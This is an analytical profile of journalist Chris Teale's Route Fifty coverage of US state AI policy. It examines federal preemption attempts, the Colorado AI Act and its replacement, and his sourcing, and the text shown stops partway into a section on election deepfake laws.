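# Chris Teale's reporting on state and local government AI policy

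## Who is Chris Teale, and whom does he write for?

Chris Teale is a journalist who covers technology in American state and local government. He is the managing editor of Route Fifty, an online trade publication for the people who run states, counties and cities. He has written regularly about artificial intelligence there since about 2023. He reports on the laws that states pass to regulate AI, attempts in Washington to override those laws, and what happens when governments use AI themselves.

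States have a large part in AI policy because Congress has done little. In October 2025, Teale (2025) linked on Bluesky to his report that state legislators wanted to regulate AI themselves in the absence of federal action. Route Fifty exists to explain what such developments mean for officials such as county technology directors and state senators.

The best evidence for Teale's title is his *Author Archive* on Nextgov, a sister site about federal technology, which lists him as "Managing Editor, Route Fifty" and includes articles up to about May 2026. His *Author Archive* on Route Fifty gives no title but includes later articles. The newest covers a speech by the presidential historian Jon Meacham, almost certainly the keynote scheduled for the October 2026 conference of ICMA, the association of city and county managers. So Teale was still writing for Route Fifty that autumn and was probably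 still its managing editor.

Teale came to the subject through local news. Talking Biz News' *Morning Consult hires Teale as tech reporter* lists the Alexandria Times and Local News Now among his employers. At Local News Now, he covered politics, business and crime in Arlington County, Virginia. In February 2018 he joined Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication on urban technology, where his subjects included ride-hailing, 5G and dockless scooters, according to a conference biography, Smart Cities Connect's *Chris Teale*. Morning Consult then hired him as a technology reporter. Route Fifty's 2024 masthead lists him as a reporter, and on Bluesky he was calling himself managing editor by the end of 2025.

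### Route Fifty and its readers

Route Fifty began in 2014 as the state and local channel of Government Executive, a publication for federal managers, and became a separate site a year later. According to Route Fifty, GCN, which had covered public-sector computing for nearly 40 years, merged into it in 2023. GovExec, a Washington company that also publishes Government Executive and Nextgov, owns Route Fifty.

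Route Fifty's *Writer's Guidelines* define its target audience as state and local "practitioners, managers and leaders", plus outsiders who deal with the public sector or are interested in how it works. Route Fifty's 2024 advisory board included a former governor of Maryland, several former mayors, the chief information officer of the National Association of Counties and the city auditor of Berkeley, California.

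Teale's readers buy technology, run it and take the blame when it fails, and many of his articles make sense only with them in mind. He has written, for example, about a small city in Utah that cut a payroll task from three days to three hours. A general newspaper would not give that much space, but the head of personnel in another small city might find it useful.

Route Fifty argues on its About page that today's leaders must be "both managers and technologists", and says it aims to guide and inspire innovative ones. Readers can therefore expect coverage that focuses mostly on how to adopt new technology well, rather than whether to adopt it. Teale does report doubts. In October 2025, for instance, he covered a warning from the think tank New America that AI could "entrench the status quo" in government, though even those researchers recommended using AI to rethink how institutions work.

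GovExec makes part of its money from companies that sell to these same officials. In a statement about its newsrooms, GovExec (2024) described itself as a "sales and marketing intelligence company" as well as a news organization, and said that it reaches more than 3.3 million "government influencers" a month. In *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020), GovExec announced that the private equity firm had taken a controlling stake in its parent group. Earning money from contractors is ordinary for a trade publication and is no evidence that they steer what Teale writes, but it is a reason to notice when a company has supplied the findings in a story.

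The same 2024 statement announced that GovExec had merged the editorial teams of Route Fifty and Nextgov/FCW under one executive editor, Jessie Bur. The editor-in-chief, Frank Konkel, explained that readers wanted more coverage of state and local technology. Before the merger, Teale's articles were already appearing on more than one of the company's sites. One of them, on federal rules for making government websites accessible to people with disabilities, appears in his Nextgov archive and in his *Author Archive* on both Government Executive and GCN, so adding up his articles across the sites would count it three times. Teale's *Author Archive* on Washington Technology, a site for contractors, lists one article, about a nonprofit's new center for AI in government.

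The sister sites tend to run stories that involve both state and federal government. On Teale's Nextgov page, 6 of 20 articles are labeled AI, and three of those follow the 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. On Route Fifty he also covers local subjects, such as the cameras and air jets that sort household waste in southeastern Virginia, so someone who knew him only from Nextgov might mistake him for a federal AI policy correspondent.

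### How much of the beat is AI

In December 2025, 5 of the 20 articles in Teale's *Author Archive* on Route Fifty were labeled AI. Another five were labeled cybersecurity, and five more "digital government", which included broadband funding, cloud computing and state social media laws. The rest were under personnel, infrastructure and "emerging tech", which that month covered drones and air taxis. Two of the AI articles were about federal moves against state AI laws. The other three were about the new post of state chief AI officer, waste-sorting cameras, and electric utilities' trouble powering data centers.

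The autumn 2026 page has the same proportion, five in 20, but the subjects have moved. Three of the five are about data centers:

- Colorado Springs wants to attract them without upsetting its residents.
- The US House passed a bill requiring state regulators to have a strategy for making large consumers pay for their own power.
- A poll found that 46% of Americans oppose a data center in their community and 26% support one.

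A fourth article, on executive orders by two governors, also touches on data centers. Two pages of 20 articles are weak evidence for a trend, but the change fits the readership, since a city council has to decide on a zoning application whether or not Congress passes an AI law.

The AI label is only a rough guide to an article's subject. No article on the GCN page, which dates from April 2024, has the label, but three are plainly about AI. One covers staff training, another covers election deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people), and in the third, experts say AI is a tool, not innovation in itself. A 2026 article on how "cyber ranges", closed environments for rehearsing a cyberattack, can build trust in AI has the cybersecurity label. The article on utilities has the AI label but is mostly about electricity.

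Teale used to cover elections more. Four of the 20 articles from April 2024 are about elections, including the one on deepfakes. That year Teale also covered a Senate AI plan that would have given local election offices grants to defend themselves against AI. Neither of the two later Route Fifty pages has an election story, which is a little odd for the autumn of a midterm year.

### Laws, use policies and preemption

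States write two kinds of rules about AI, and Teale covers both. The first is a law that binds companies and residents, such as the Colorado AI Act, signed in 2024, which regulates AI used in decisions such as hiring and housing. A company that ignores such a law can face legal action by the state. The second is an AI use policy, which binds only the government's own agencies and employees. It might specify which chatbot a caseworker may use, what personal data she may paste into it, and who has to check the answer before a letter goes out. If she breaks the policy, her manager normally handles it.

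The difference came up at a panel that Route Fifty held in June 2024. Katy Ruckle, chief privacy officer at Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, was one of the speakers. According to the agency's account, *Katy Ruckle represents Washington on a national AI panel* (2024), most states by then had policies for AI use in government, while only some had enacted broader legislation in areas like elections and consumer protection. A governor or a technology chief can usually issue a policy without a vote in the legislature or a fight with the industry, which helps explain why the policies came first.

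The two overlap. Governments buy much of their software, so rules about purchasing also affect vendors. Ruckle had recently published guidance on how public bodies in Washington should procure automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports decisions about people. A company that ignores such guidance could lose the state as a customer. Executive orders are another mixed case. In 2026, Teale reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an order to boost oversight of AI. That order was an instruction to the executive branch, and a governor's order generally cannot create duties for private firms as a statute can.

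Federal law can also displace state or local law on the same subject, which is called preemption. It follows from the US Constitution, under which a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. In November 2025, Teale covered several states that were considering laws to let them take down drones in their airspace, although the federal government has ultimate authority over airspace. Suppose a legislature allows county sheriffs to bring down any drone that hovers over a jail. If federal law reserves that decision for federal agencies, a court will refuse to apply the state's law, however sensible it is, and a sheriff who relied on it may have no protection. The law can stay in the state code for years without having any force.

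Congress can also preempt state laws deliberately, by writing the override into a bill. In 2026 Teale reported on two data privacy bills from House Republican leaders that would replace the states' existing privacy laws with a national rule. The AI moratorium that Congress debated in 2025, by contrast, would have halted state enforcement for ten years without setting a federal standard. Teale also reported warnings that lawmakers might preempt local authority as they looked for ways to speed up permits for broadband projects.

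### Reading the articles for their author's views

Most of the opinions in Teale's articles are other people's. In his December 2025 story on President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, for example, the phrase "dereliction of duty" comes from state leaders. Many of his headlines end in "expert says", "report says" or "lawmaker says". Route Fifty labels opinion pieces "COMMENTARY", including one from 2026 arguing that free AI models will not fix scarce public services. None of the articles on Teale's archive pages has that label.

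Teale's choice of subjects is some evidence of what he thinks. Between the spring and the end of 2025 he wrote at least five articles on federal attempts to override state AI laws, so he evidently thought the matter important to his readers, though the number of articles doesn't show which side he favors. His choice is also not entirely free, because many of his stories come from conferences. In October 2025 he posted five stories in eight days from the annual meeting of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). His later choices are probably better evidence of his views than his earlier ones, since a managing editor has more say over coverage than the staff reporter he was in 2024.

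His choice of sources needs the same caution. A reporter at a conference of state technology chiefs can quote the chiefs, but not a tenant whose application an algorithm rejected. If an article quotes three opponents of preemption and no supporter, the reason may be the reporter's sympathies or who was in the room. Some of his sources also have something to sell. In October 2025, he covered a report from Keeper Security, which sells security software, that AI had hit schools "like a ton of bricks". Its survey found that most education leaders worry about AI-related incidents. That may well be true, but Keeper has a commercial interest in school districts believing it.

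Few sentences in Teale's reporting lack attribution. He moderated the June 2024 panel, but a moderator's role is to ask questions. Route Fifty's event page lists Ruckle on that panel alongside Maryland's senior adviser for responsible AI, Nishant Shah, and Boston's chief information officer, Santiago Garces. Teale does not appear to have given an interview or signed a commentary that sets out his own view of AI.

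Teale's Bluesky posts come closest to stating his own opinions. In October 2025, he wrote about states' interest in regulating AI: "It's unlikely to die down anytime soon." The headline of the article he linked to attributes the same prediction to an expert, so he was probably summarizing the article without the attribution. He presumably found the prediction credible, or he would have distanced himself from it. A few days earlier, he had shared NASCIO's count of more than 100 uses of generative AI in state government and added, "It's only going to accelerate in the coming years." That may be his own forecast, but it is about how much AI governments will use, and he did not say whether he would welcome the increase.

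## What has he reported about federal attempts to override state AI laws?

As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws. That month, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which would displace stronger state laws. In May 2025, by contrast, the House voted to stop states from enforcing any AI law for ten years.

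Teale's five confirmed articles from 2025 cover that attempt and later ones. Two more Route Fifty articles cover what those five leave out, the House vote and a bill drafted in June 2026. He may well have written both, but neither is in his author archives.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill that President Trump called "big, beautiful". In Nextgov/FCW's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*, Teale quoted the clause, which would have barred any state "or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Political subdivisions include counties and cities, so the ban would have affected many of his readers directly. His opening sentence mentioned only new laws, but the clause also covered laws already in force.

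Budget reconciliation would let Republicans pass a ban on enforcing state AI laws without Democratic votes, because the Senate can approve a reconciliation bill by simple majority. But under the Byrd Rule, senators can object to a provision that has little to do with the budget. The ban is not obviously about federal money, and Teale warned that it might not survive in the Senate.

*US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* covered opposition to the moratorium, including from some members of the president's own party. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had reportedly promised to fight the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn pointed out that her state, Tennessee, already protected recording artists from AI imitations,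 and she wanted a federal law in place before any moratorium. Forty state attorneys general also objected, noting that some of the laws at risk were many years old. The Route Fifty article makes a small error in placing Representative Russ Fulcher, who represents Idaho, in Indiana.

In June the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the outright ban with a provision under which states that wanted to regulate AI would lose federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the committee rewrote the provision because of worries about the Byrd Rule, and the money would come through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet access. The wording left it unclear how much of the $42.5 billion program was at stake, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. A state with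 many unconnected farms would find it much harder to keep an AI law than a state where nearly every home already has fast internet.

In Route Fifty's *Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban*, Teale called the new language "softer" but reported that opponents still wanted the whole provision removed. More than 200 state legislators had signed a letter against it. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised to challenge it under Senate rules. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she regretted voting for the bill, which had passed by one vote and would have failed if she had voted no.

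Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, according to the Center for American Progress. On July 1, during a 27-hour voting session described by Inside Privacy, they removed the provision by a 99–1 vote rather than through the Byrd Rule. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill two days later, and Trump signed it on July 4.

In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, Teale reported celebrations of the moratorium's removal and a warning that its supporters would try again. He also reported that 17 Republican governors had asked their party's leaders in Congress to drop the provision. They objected partly because the budget bill had allowed no proper public debate on taking the power to regulate AI from the states.

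### The executive order

By December 2025, proposals to preempt state AI laws had returned in two forms. In Route Fifty's *Threat of AI law preemption has states on edge again*, Teale described a leaked draft executive order that would withhold federal funds from states whose AI rules the White House thought too onerous. He also noted reports that House Republicans might add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. The Center for American Progress had pointed out that a new moratorium would need 60 Senate votes unless it passed through reconciliation. The defense bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year and few senators want to be seen blocking it.

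Almost 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against both ideas, and the defense bill went ahead without the moratorium, according to StateScoop. Trump then signed an order. In Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges*, Teale set out how it would work:

1. The Commerce Department and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, identify state laws that hinder the federal agenda on AI.
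2. An AI Litigation Task Force, led by the Justice Department, challenges those laws in court.
3. Commerce tells the states concerned that they cannot have BEAD non-deployment funds, meaning the money left for purposes other than building networks.
4. Other federal agencies take their own steps to preempt the laws.

The White House cited the Colorado AI Act as its example of an onerous law. Teale's opening sentence described the order as "preempting" state laws, which overstates the procedure he then explained. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, makes this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

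Teale also listed exemptions, including child safety, data centers and state governments' own purchasing and use of AI. In the order's text, these exemptions limit only the bill the White House was to propose to Congress, so a state could not rely on them if the task force sued. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House separately said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

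Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns against preemption, doubted that the order would hold up in court. He said in a statement that it would "hit a brick wall" and objected to its reading of the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. The administration argues that a state law can be invalid if it burdens that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. LawAI, a legal think tank, had also been doubtful when it analyzed the leaked draft. It argued that if the best-known state laws were vulnerable, the companies that had to comply with them would already have sued, and none had.

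xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did sue Colorado in 2026, and enforcement of the state's law stopped. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favors free markets, treats the case as the task force's first win. The case counts only slightly against Carson's prediction, because the law had not yet taken effect in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), and one halted law is weak evidence of how courts will treat the others. The prediction of Doug Robinson, executive director of NASCIO, the state technology chiefs' association, has held up better so far. He expected a "long, drawn-out court battle" lasting years, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026), another article without a confirmed author.

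### Broadband money as leverage

The threat to broadband money could work without a court ruling, because a legislature that fears losing the money may drop a bill. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* gives two examples from spring 2026. In Missouri, an AI liability bill ran into objections that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. In Tennessee, lawmakers stripped down a bill on the most advanced AI models after the White House intervened. Both states have Republican legislatures, so the pressure was not only on Democrats in California and New York.

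Teale explains why the money mattered to people with no interest in AI policy. In December 2025, more than 160 legislators from 28 states wrote that BEAD would fall short of its purpose without the non-deployment funds. They wanted to spend the money on needs including telecom worker training, faster permitting, cybersecurity and telehealth. A state broadband director could therefore lose a training program because of a law on hiring algorithms.

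Teale reported in late 2025 that the first 18 revised state plans had saved $6 billion, according to the federal agency that runs BEAD. In 2026, he reported that about $21 billion remained, roughly half of the program, and that states could use at least some of it to connect places still without service. That somewhat reduced what states stood to lose, but the White House had already had months to use the uncertainty.

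### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's Nextgov article *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

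Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* covered the reaction to the draft. More than 200 lawmakers from 42 states had signed an open letter against it. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called it "an incredibly broad preemption regime". Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that people could lose jobs, housing or health care to faulty AI.

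The draft's breadth depends on what counts as development. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, found that the draft would not override state rules on AI after deployment or laws of general applicability. On this reading, a state could still regulate companion chatbots, but it might not be able to enforce a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to follow safety rules. Many of the harms Montoya-Boyer described happen when an employer or landlord uses a finished system, so states could probably still have addressed much of what worried her. The lawmakers countered in their letter that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover.

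Lawyers who had read the draft closely disagreed about it too. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thought its "sweeping" preemption made it harmful as written. A critic replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the preemption was "extremely narrow". The Route Fifty article included none of this, and the draft sounds there much like the 2025 moratorium with a shorter term.

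### Laboratories and patchworks

State officials in these articles repeatedly call the states "laboratories of democracy". Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, explained to Teale by email that states are closest to the people, and that when they try different rules, everyone can see which ones work. Opponents of a federal override also say Congress has nothing to replace the state laws with. Carson compared AI to social media, which Congress left alone for a decade.

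Supporters of preemption answer that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies as they compete with China. The main supporter in Teale's articles is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, who in May 2025 pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills pending in the states. That number overstates the burden on companies, because most bills never become law.

After the moratorium failed, Thierer also argued that the states' rights case does not work when only the largest states set the standard for everyone, as he expected California and New York to do. This conflicts somewhat with his complaint about a patchwork, since companies that all follow California's rules have one standard in practice, even if Thierer thinks it a bad one. But it is a real problem for the argument that states can serve as laboratories. Maryland legislators can learn from a rule on chatbots in Utah's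 clinics without their state living under it, but if California requires a developer to change how it trains a model, people in Maryland get the changed model whether they want it or not. In testimony to Congress, Thierer argued on similar grounds that Congress should stop state AI mandates from reaching beyond the state's borders.

The case for local experiments is therefore stronger for rules on how people use AI than for rules on how companies build it. The Great American AI Act made roughly the same distinction. The complaint that Congress offers no replacement applies more to the moratorium than to the 2026 draft, which offered one, though critics thought it too weak.

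As a compromise, Robinson wanted federal minimum standards that states could build on. These would guarantee residents of every state some protection, but they wouldn't satisfy Thierer, because companies would still face different rules in different states.

States do not always apply the argument about being closer to residents when they deal with their own cities and counties. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), which has no confirmed author, reported that nine states had considered 12 bills to limit what their cities and counties could do about AI. The count comes from the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that opposes such limits. Lawmakers who use the argument against Congress may have trouble explaining these bills, since a city council is closer to its residents than a state legislature is.

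### Where the quotations come from

Seven articles are enough to show a pattern in the sources.

| Article | Against preemption | For preemption |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Statements from ARI and a House Democrat; emails from NASCIO and the Center for Democracy and Technology | Email from Thierer |
| House vote, May 2025 (author unconfirmed) | Statement from ARI; letters from state officials; remarks by two senators | Three House Republicans and Thierer, mostly at a hearing |
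| Senate version, June 2025 | Statement from ARI and a letter it coordinated; speech; roundtable; one interview | Nobody |
| Senate defeat, July 2025 | Joint statement; governors' letter; ARI press conference | Two online posts, one by Thierer |
| Leaked order, December 2025 | Joint statement; several letters; email from Schneier | Two words from the head of the Federal Communications Commission |
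| Signed order, December 2025 | Statements from ARI and others; legislators' letter | White House; statement from a trade group; email from a company |
| Draft act, June 2026 (author unconfirmed) | ARI press conference and a letter it released | Nobody |

ARI appears in six of the seven, including four of Teale's five, because it organized letters, held press conferences and sent out statements, which are what a reporter on a deadline needs. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, ARI's announcement of the June 2026 letter, names a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican as the letter's leaders. The signatures of 200 elected officials are news whoever collects them, but a reader who sees lawmakers, professors and civil rights groups all objecting may not realize how often the same nonprofit brought them together.

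In June 2025, Teale wrote that ARI had "pointed to new research" on the laws that a moratorium would block. The research was probably *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper that ARI itself published. Haykel, an ARI analyst, took enacted state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and government use of AI, and judged how likely the moratorium was to void each one. The method is reasonable, but readers should have been told that a party to the dispute had done the research.

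Only one quotation in the seven articles is identified as coming from an interview. In it, Asha Palmer of Skillsoft, a training company, said that a harm in California may not be one in Maryland or Texas. The rest come from emails, prepared statements, letters and public events, where a reporter has less chance to challenge a weak argument. Nobody in the articles asks Thierer how companies can face 50 different rules if they all follow California, or asks Carson which state laws he would give up for a good federal one.

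The headlines and summaries sometimes go further than the quotations support. The article on the signed order reports that state and local leaders believed it would fail in court, but the two people quoted as saying so, Carson and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, both run advocacy groups. The phrase "dereliction of duty" in the article's summary came from one California state senator, Thomas Umberg, who said it a month earlier in response to reports of the order.

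Most of the articles include the views of people who support preemption, and the July 2025 article gives Thierer several paragraphs. The two that don't are the weak ones. In June 2026 the sponsors' case was easy to find. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Representative Erin Houchin argued that the draft set one standard for building models while leaving states free to protect children. The articles also leave out the big AI developers, although they have a great deal to gain from preemption. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that sought it.

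The R Street Institute reposted Teale's first article on its website under the original headline but kept only the two paragraphs about Thierer. The excerpt is one-sided because it omits the four critics of the moratorium whom Teale quoted.

### After the July 2025 warning

The warning that supporters would try again proved right within five months. Teale attributed it to experts, but the clearest prediction he quoted came from the ALFA Institute, a technology accelerator backed by the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, which wrote that the idea would "live to fight another day". The institute wanted the moratorium, so its prediction was also a promise. Teale himself wrote that another moratorium "won't be easy, if this episode is anything to go by", and he was also right. Supporters tried the defense bill, the executive order, a White House framework in March 2026 that asked Congress to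 act, and the Great American AI Act, but none produced a preemption statute. They had more success putting pressure on individual states.

Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In a statement published by Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters welcomed uniform standards in place of a patchwork. Transformer reported that by December Trahan had revised the bill, and that her version would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards.

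The dispute over federal preemption continues. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a debate between a technology industry representative, a privacy advocate and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whom Teale had quoted opposing the moratorium 17 months earlier. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterms but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

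Teale's confirmed coverage of AI preemption ends with the signed order. None of the 20 articles on his autumn 2026 archive page is about preemption. The closest is about data privacy, where opponents of state laws also want Congress to set one national rule. A Virginia delegate told him that states would keep legislating anyway because residents are scared of technology and want help.

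## What has he reported about the state AI laws themselves?

Teale's author archives list fewer articles on what state AI laws contain than on federal attempts to override them. The most detailed article on the laws' contents, from April 2024, is about election deepfakes. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) covers the Colorado AI Act, the first broad state law on AI. Teale may have written that article, but his byline is unconfirmed.

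Colorado tried to regulate AI in hiring, housing, lending and other areas with a single law, but repealed it in 2026 before it took effect. The deepfake laws each deal with only one problem, but a federal judge found that Montana's probably violates the First Amendment.

### What the Colorado AI Act required

The Act applied to "high-risk" AI systems. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, these were systems that make or help make consequential decisions, such as those about someone's job, education, finances or housing. The Act required both developers, which build such systems, and deployers, which use them, to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a characteristic such as age, race, sex or disability.

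Because the definition included impact, a company could cause algorithmic discrimination without meaning to. Suppose a hospital buys software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and the software marks down anyone with a gap in employment. Although nobody set it to consider sex, it will tend to rank mothers lower than equally qualified men. Whether that is unlawful depends on ordinary discrimination law, which may allow the criterion if the job requires it.

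Under the Act, the hospital would have needed a policy covering how it would find and reduce discrimination and which staff would do this, according to SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, a summary by a software industry association. It would also have had to assess the software every year and after each substantial change, keep the assessments for three years, and tell applicants about the system and their rights. People would have had a way to appeal decisions that went against them, according to StateScoop's *Colorado legislature approves delaying state AI act by five months* (2025). The software's developer would have had to publish a list of its high-risk systems.

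According to the legal publisher JD Supra, only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. This meant a rejected nurse could not have sued under it herself.

Route Fifty briefly summarized the main duties and wrote that companies would have to "avoid" discrimination. That is stricter than the Act's standard of reasonable care. A developer that had tested its software properly might have met that standard even if the software later turned out to be biased.

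### The failed deal and the delay

KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station, reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 with "reservations" about its potential "to tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025, Polis called legislators back for a special session on the budget and the AI law. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* reported four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

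After six days, the legislators gave up on rewriting the law and postponed it. The House first chose October 1, 2026, as the new effective date, but then agreed with the Senate on June 30, 2026, and passed the delay 48 to 14, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

Route Fifty attributed the failure mainly to a dispute over liability. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the Act, had negotiated a compromise that made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. In the hospital example, the software company would have had to share the cost of any harm even though it never dealt with the applicants. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the provision "harmful" and warned of "higher legal risks for all businesses". Rodriguez said the technology industry had turned against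 the compromise overnight.

It is reasonable to hold the developer liable, because the hospital cannot easily inspect software it has bought and the developer can correct a bias for every customer at once. It is also reasonable to limit that liability, because a developer has little control over a customer that uses a tool for a job it was never meant to do. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described a proposal Polis released in March 2026 that took account of both points. The developer would be liable if a customer used the system as designed, and the customer would be liable if it modified the system or used it in an unintended way.

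Supporters backed the Act largely because people often don't know that software was used to evaluate them. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told StateScoop that Coloradans should not have to wait to understand how "opaque algorithms" were affecting their lives. In his email to Route Fifty, he called the Act's requirements "common-sense" and said that people had already suffered documented harms. The article includes no examples of those harms, though one would have helped readers judge whether the requirements were worth the trouble.

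Businesses also complained that the wording was vague and could cover low-risk systems. Colorado's budget director estimated that compliance would cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said it could reach $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Route Fifty left out these costs, although many of its readers work for agencies that would have had to plan for them.

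The article also makes the dispute look more like a fight between Rodriguez and the technology industry than it was. It reports, without clear attribution, that Big Tech companies "torpedoed" the deal. Lobbying clearly mattered, but five other leading Colorado Democrats had also pressed for a delay that year, according to KUNC, even though their party had passed the Act. They included US Senator Michael Bennet and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce the Act.

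The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Route Fifty* page reposts three paragraphs of the article and accidentally changes their meaning. According to the first, lawmakers agreed only on a delay. In the next, the Chamber calls "that provision" harmful. In the full article, "that provision" refers to joint liability, but anyone who reads only the excerpt will think the Chamber opposed the delay.

Three days after the session, Oduro (2025) correctly warned in Tech Policy Press that the industry now had another legislative session to weaken the law or get it repealed.

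### xAI's lawsuit and the repeal

xAI asked a federal court to block the Act on April 9, 2026. It argued that the Act compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case with a complaint of its own. It argued that the Act forced companies to discriminate by race and sex, presumably because a developer worried about unequal results might adjust its system to favor some groups.

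A magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Act on April 27. HR Dive (2026) reported that the pause followed a joint motion, so the judge did not have to decide whether the Act was constitutional.

The legislature then replaced the 2024 Act before it took effect. On May 14 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which Rodriguez also sponsored. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the bill as having broad bipartisan support. The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, and it gives consumers rights to information about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

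The biggest change is that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. Legislators also dropped the impact assessments. Under the new law, the hospital will have to be open about its software but won't have to check it for bias every year. If the software discriminates, a rejected nurse will still have to rely on ordinary civil rights law, as she would have under the old Act.

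It is hard to tell how far federal pressure caused the repeal. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. But Polis had doubts on the day he signed the Act, 19 months before the president's executive order. Federal pressure probably strengthened opponents who already had the governor's sympathy.

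By July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement and taken the position that Colorado had not narrowed its AI law enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration's proposal specifically mentioned the law Colorado had already repealed.

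The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the debate is now over the attorney general's rules for applying it. In an October letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the attorney general later, and asked for an estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

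### Election deepfakes

Teale's 2024 Route Fifty article, *Election laws fighting AI deepfakes need to be targeted and adaptable*, begins with a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in the state's primary. State officials opened an investigation, a federal agency ordered the people responsible to stop, and the League of Women Voters sued a political consultant and two telecom companies.

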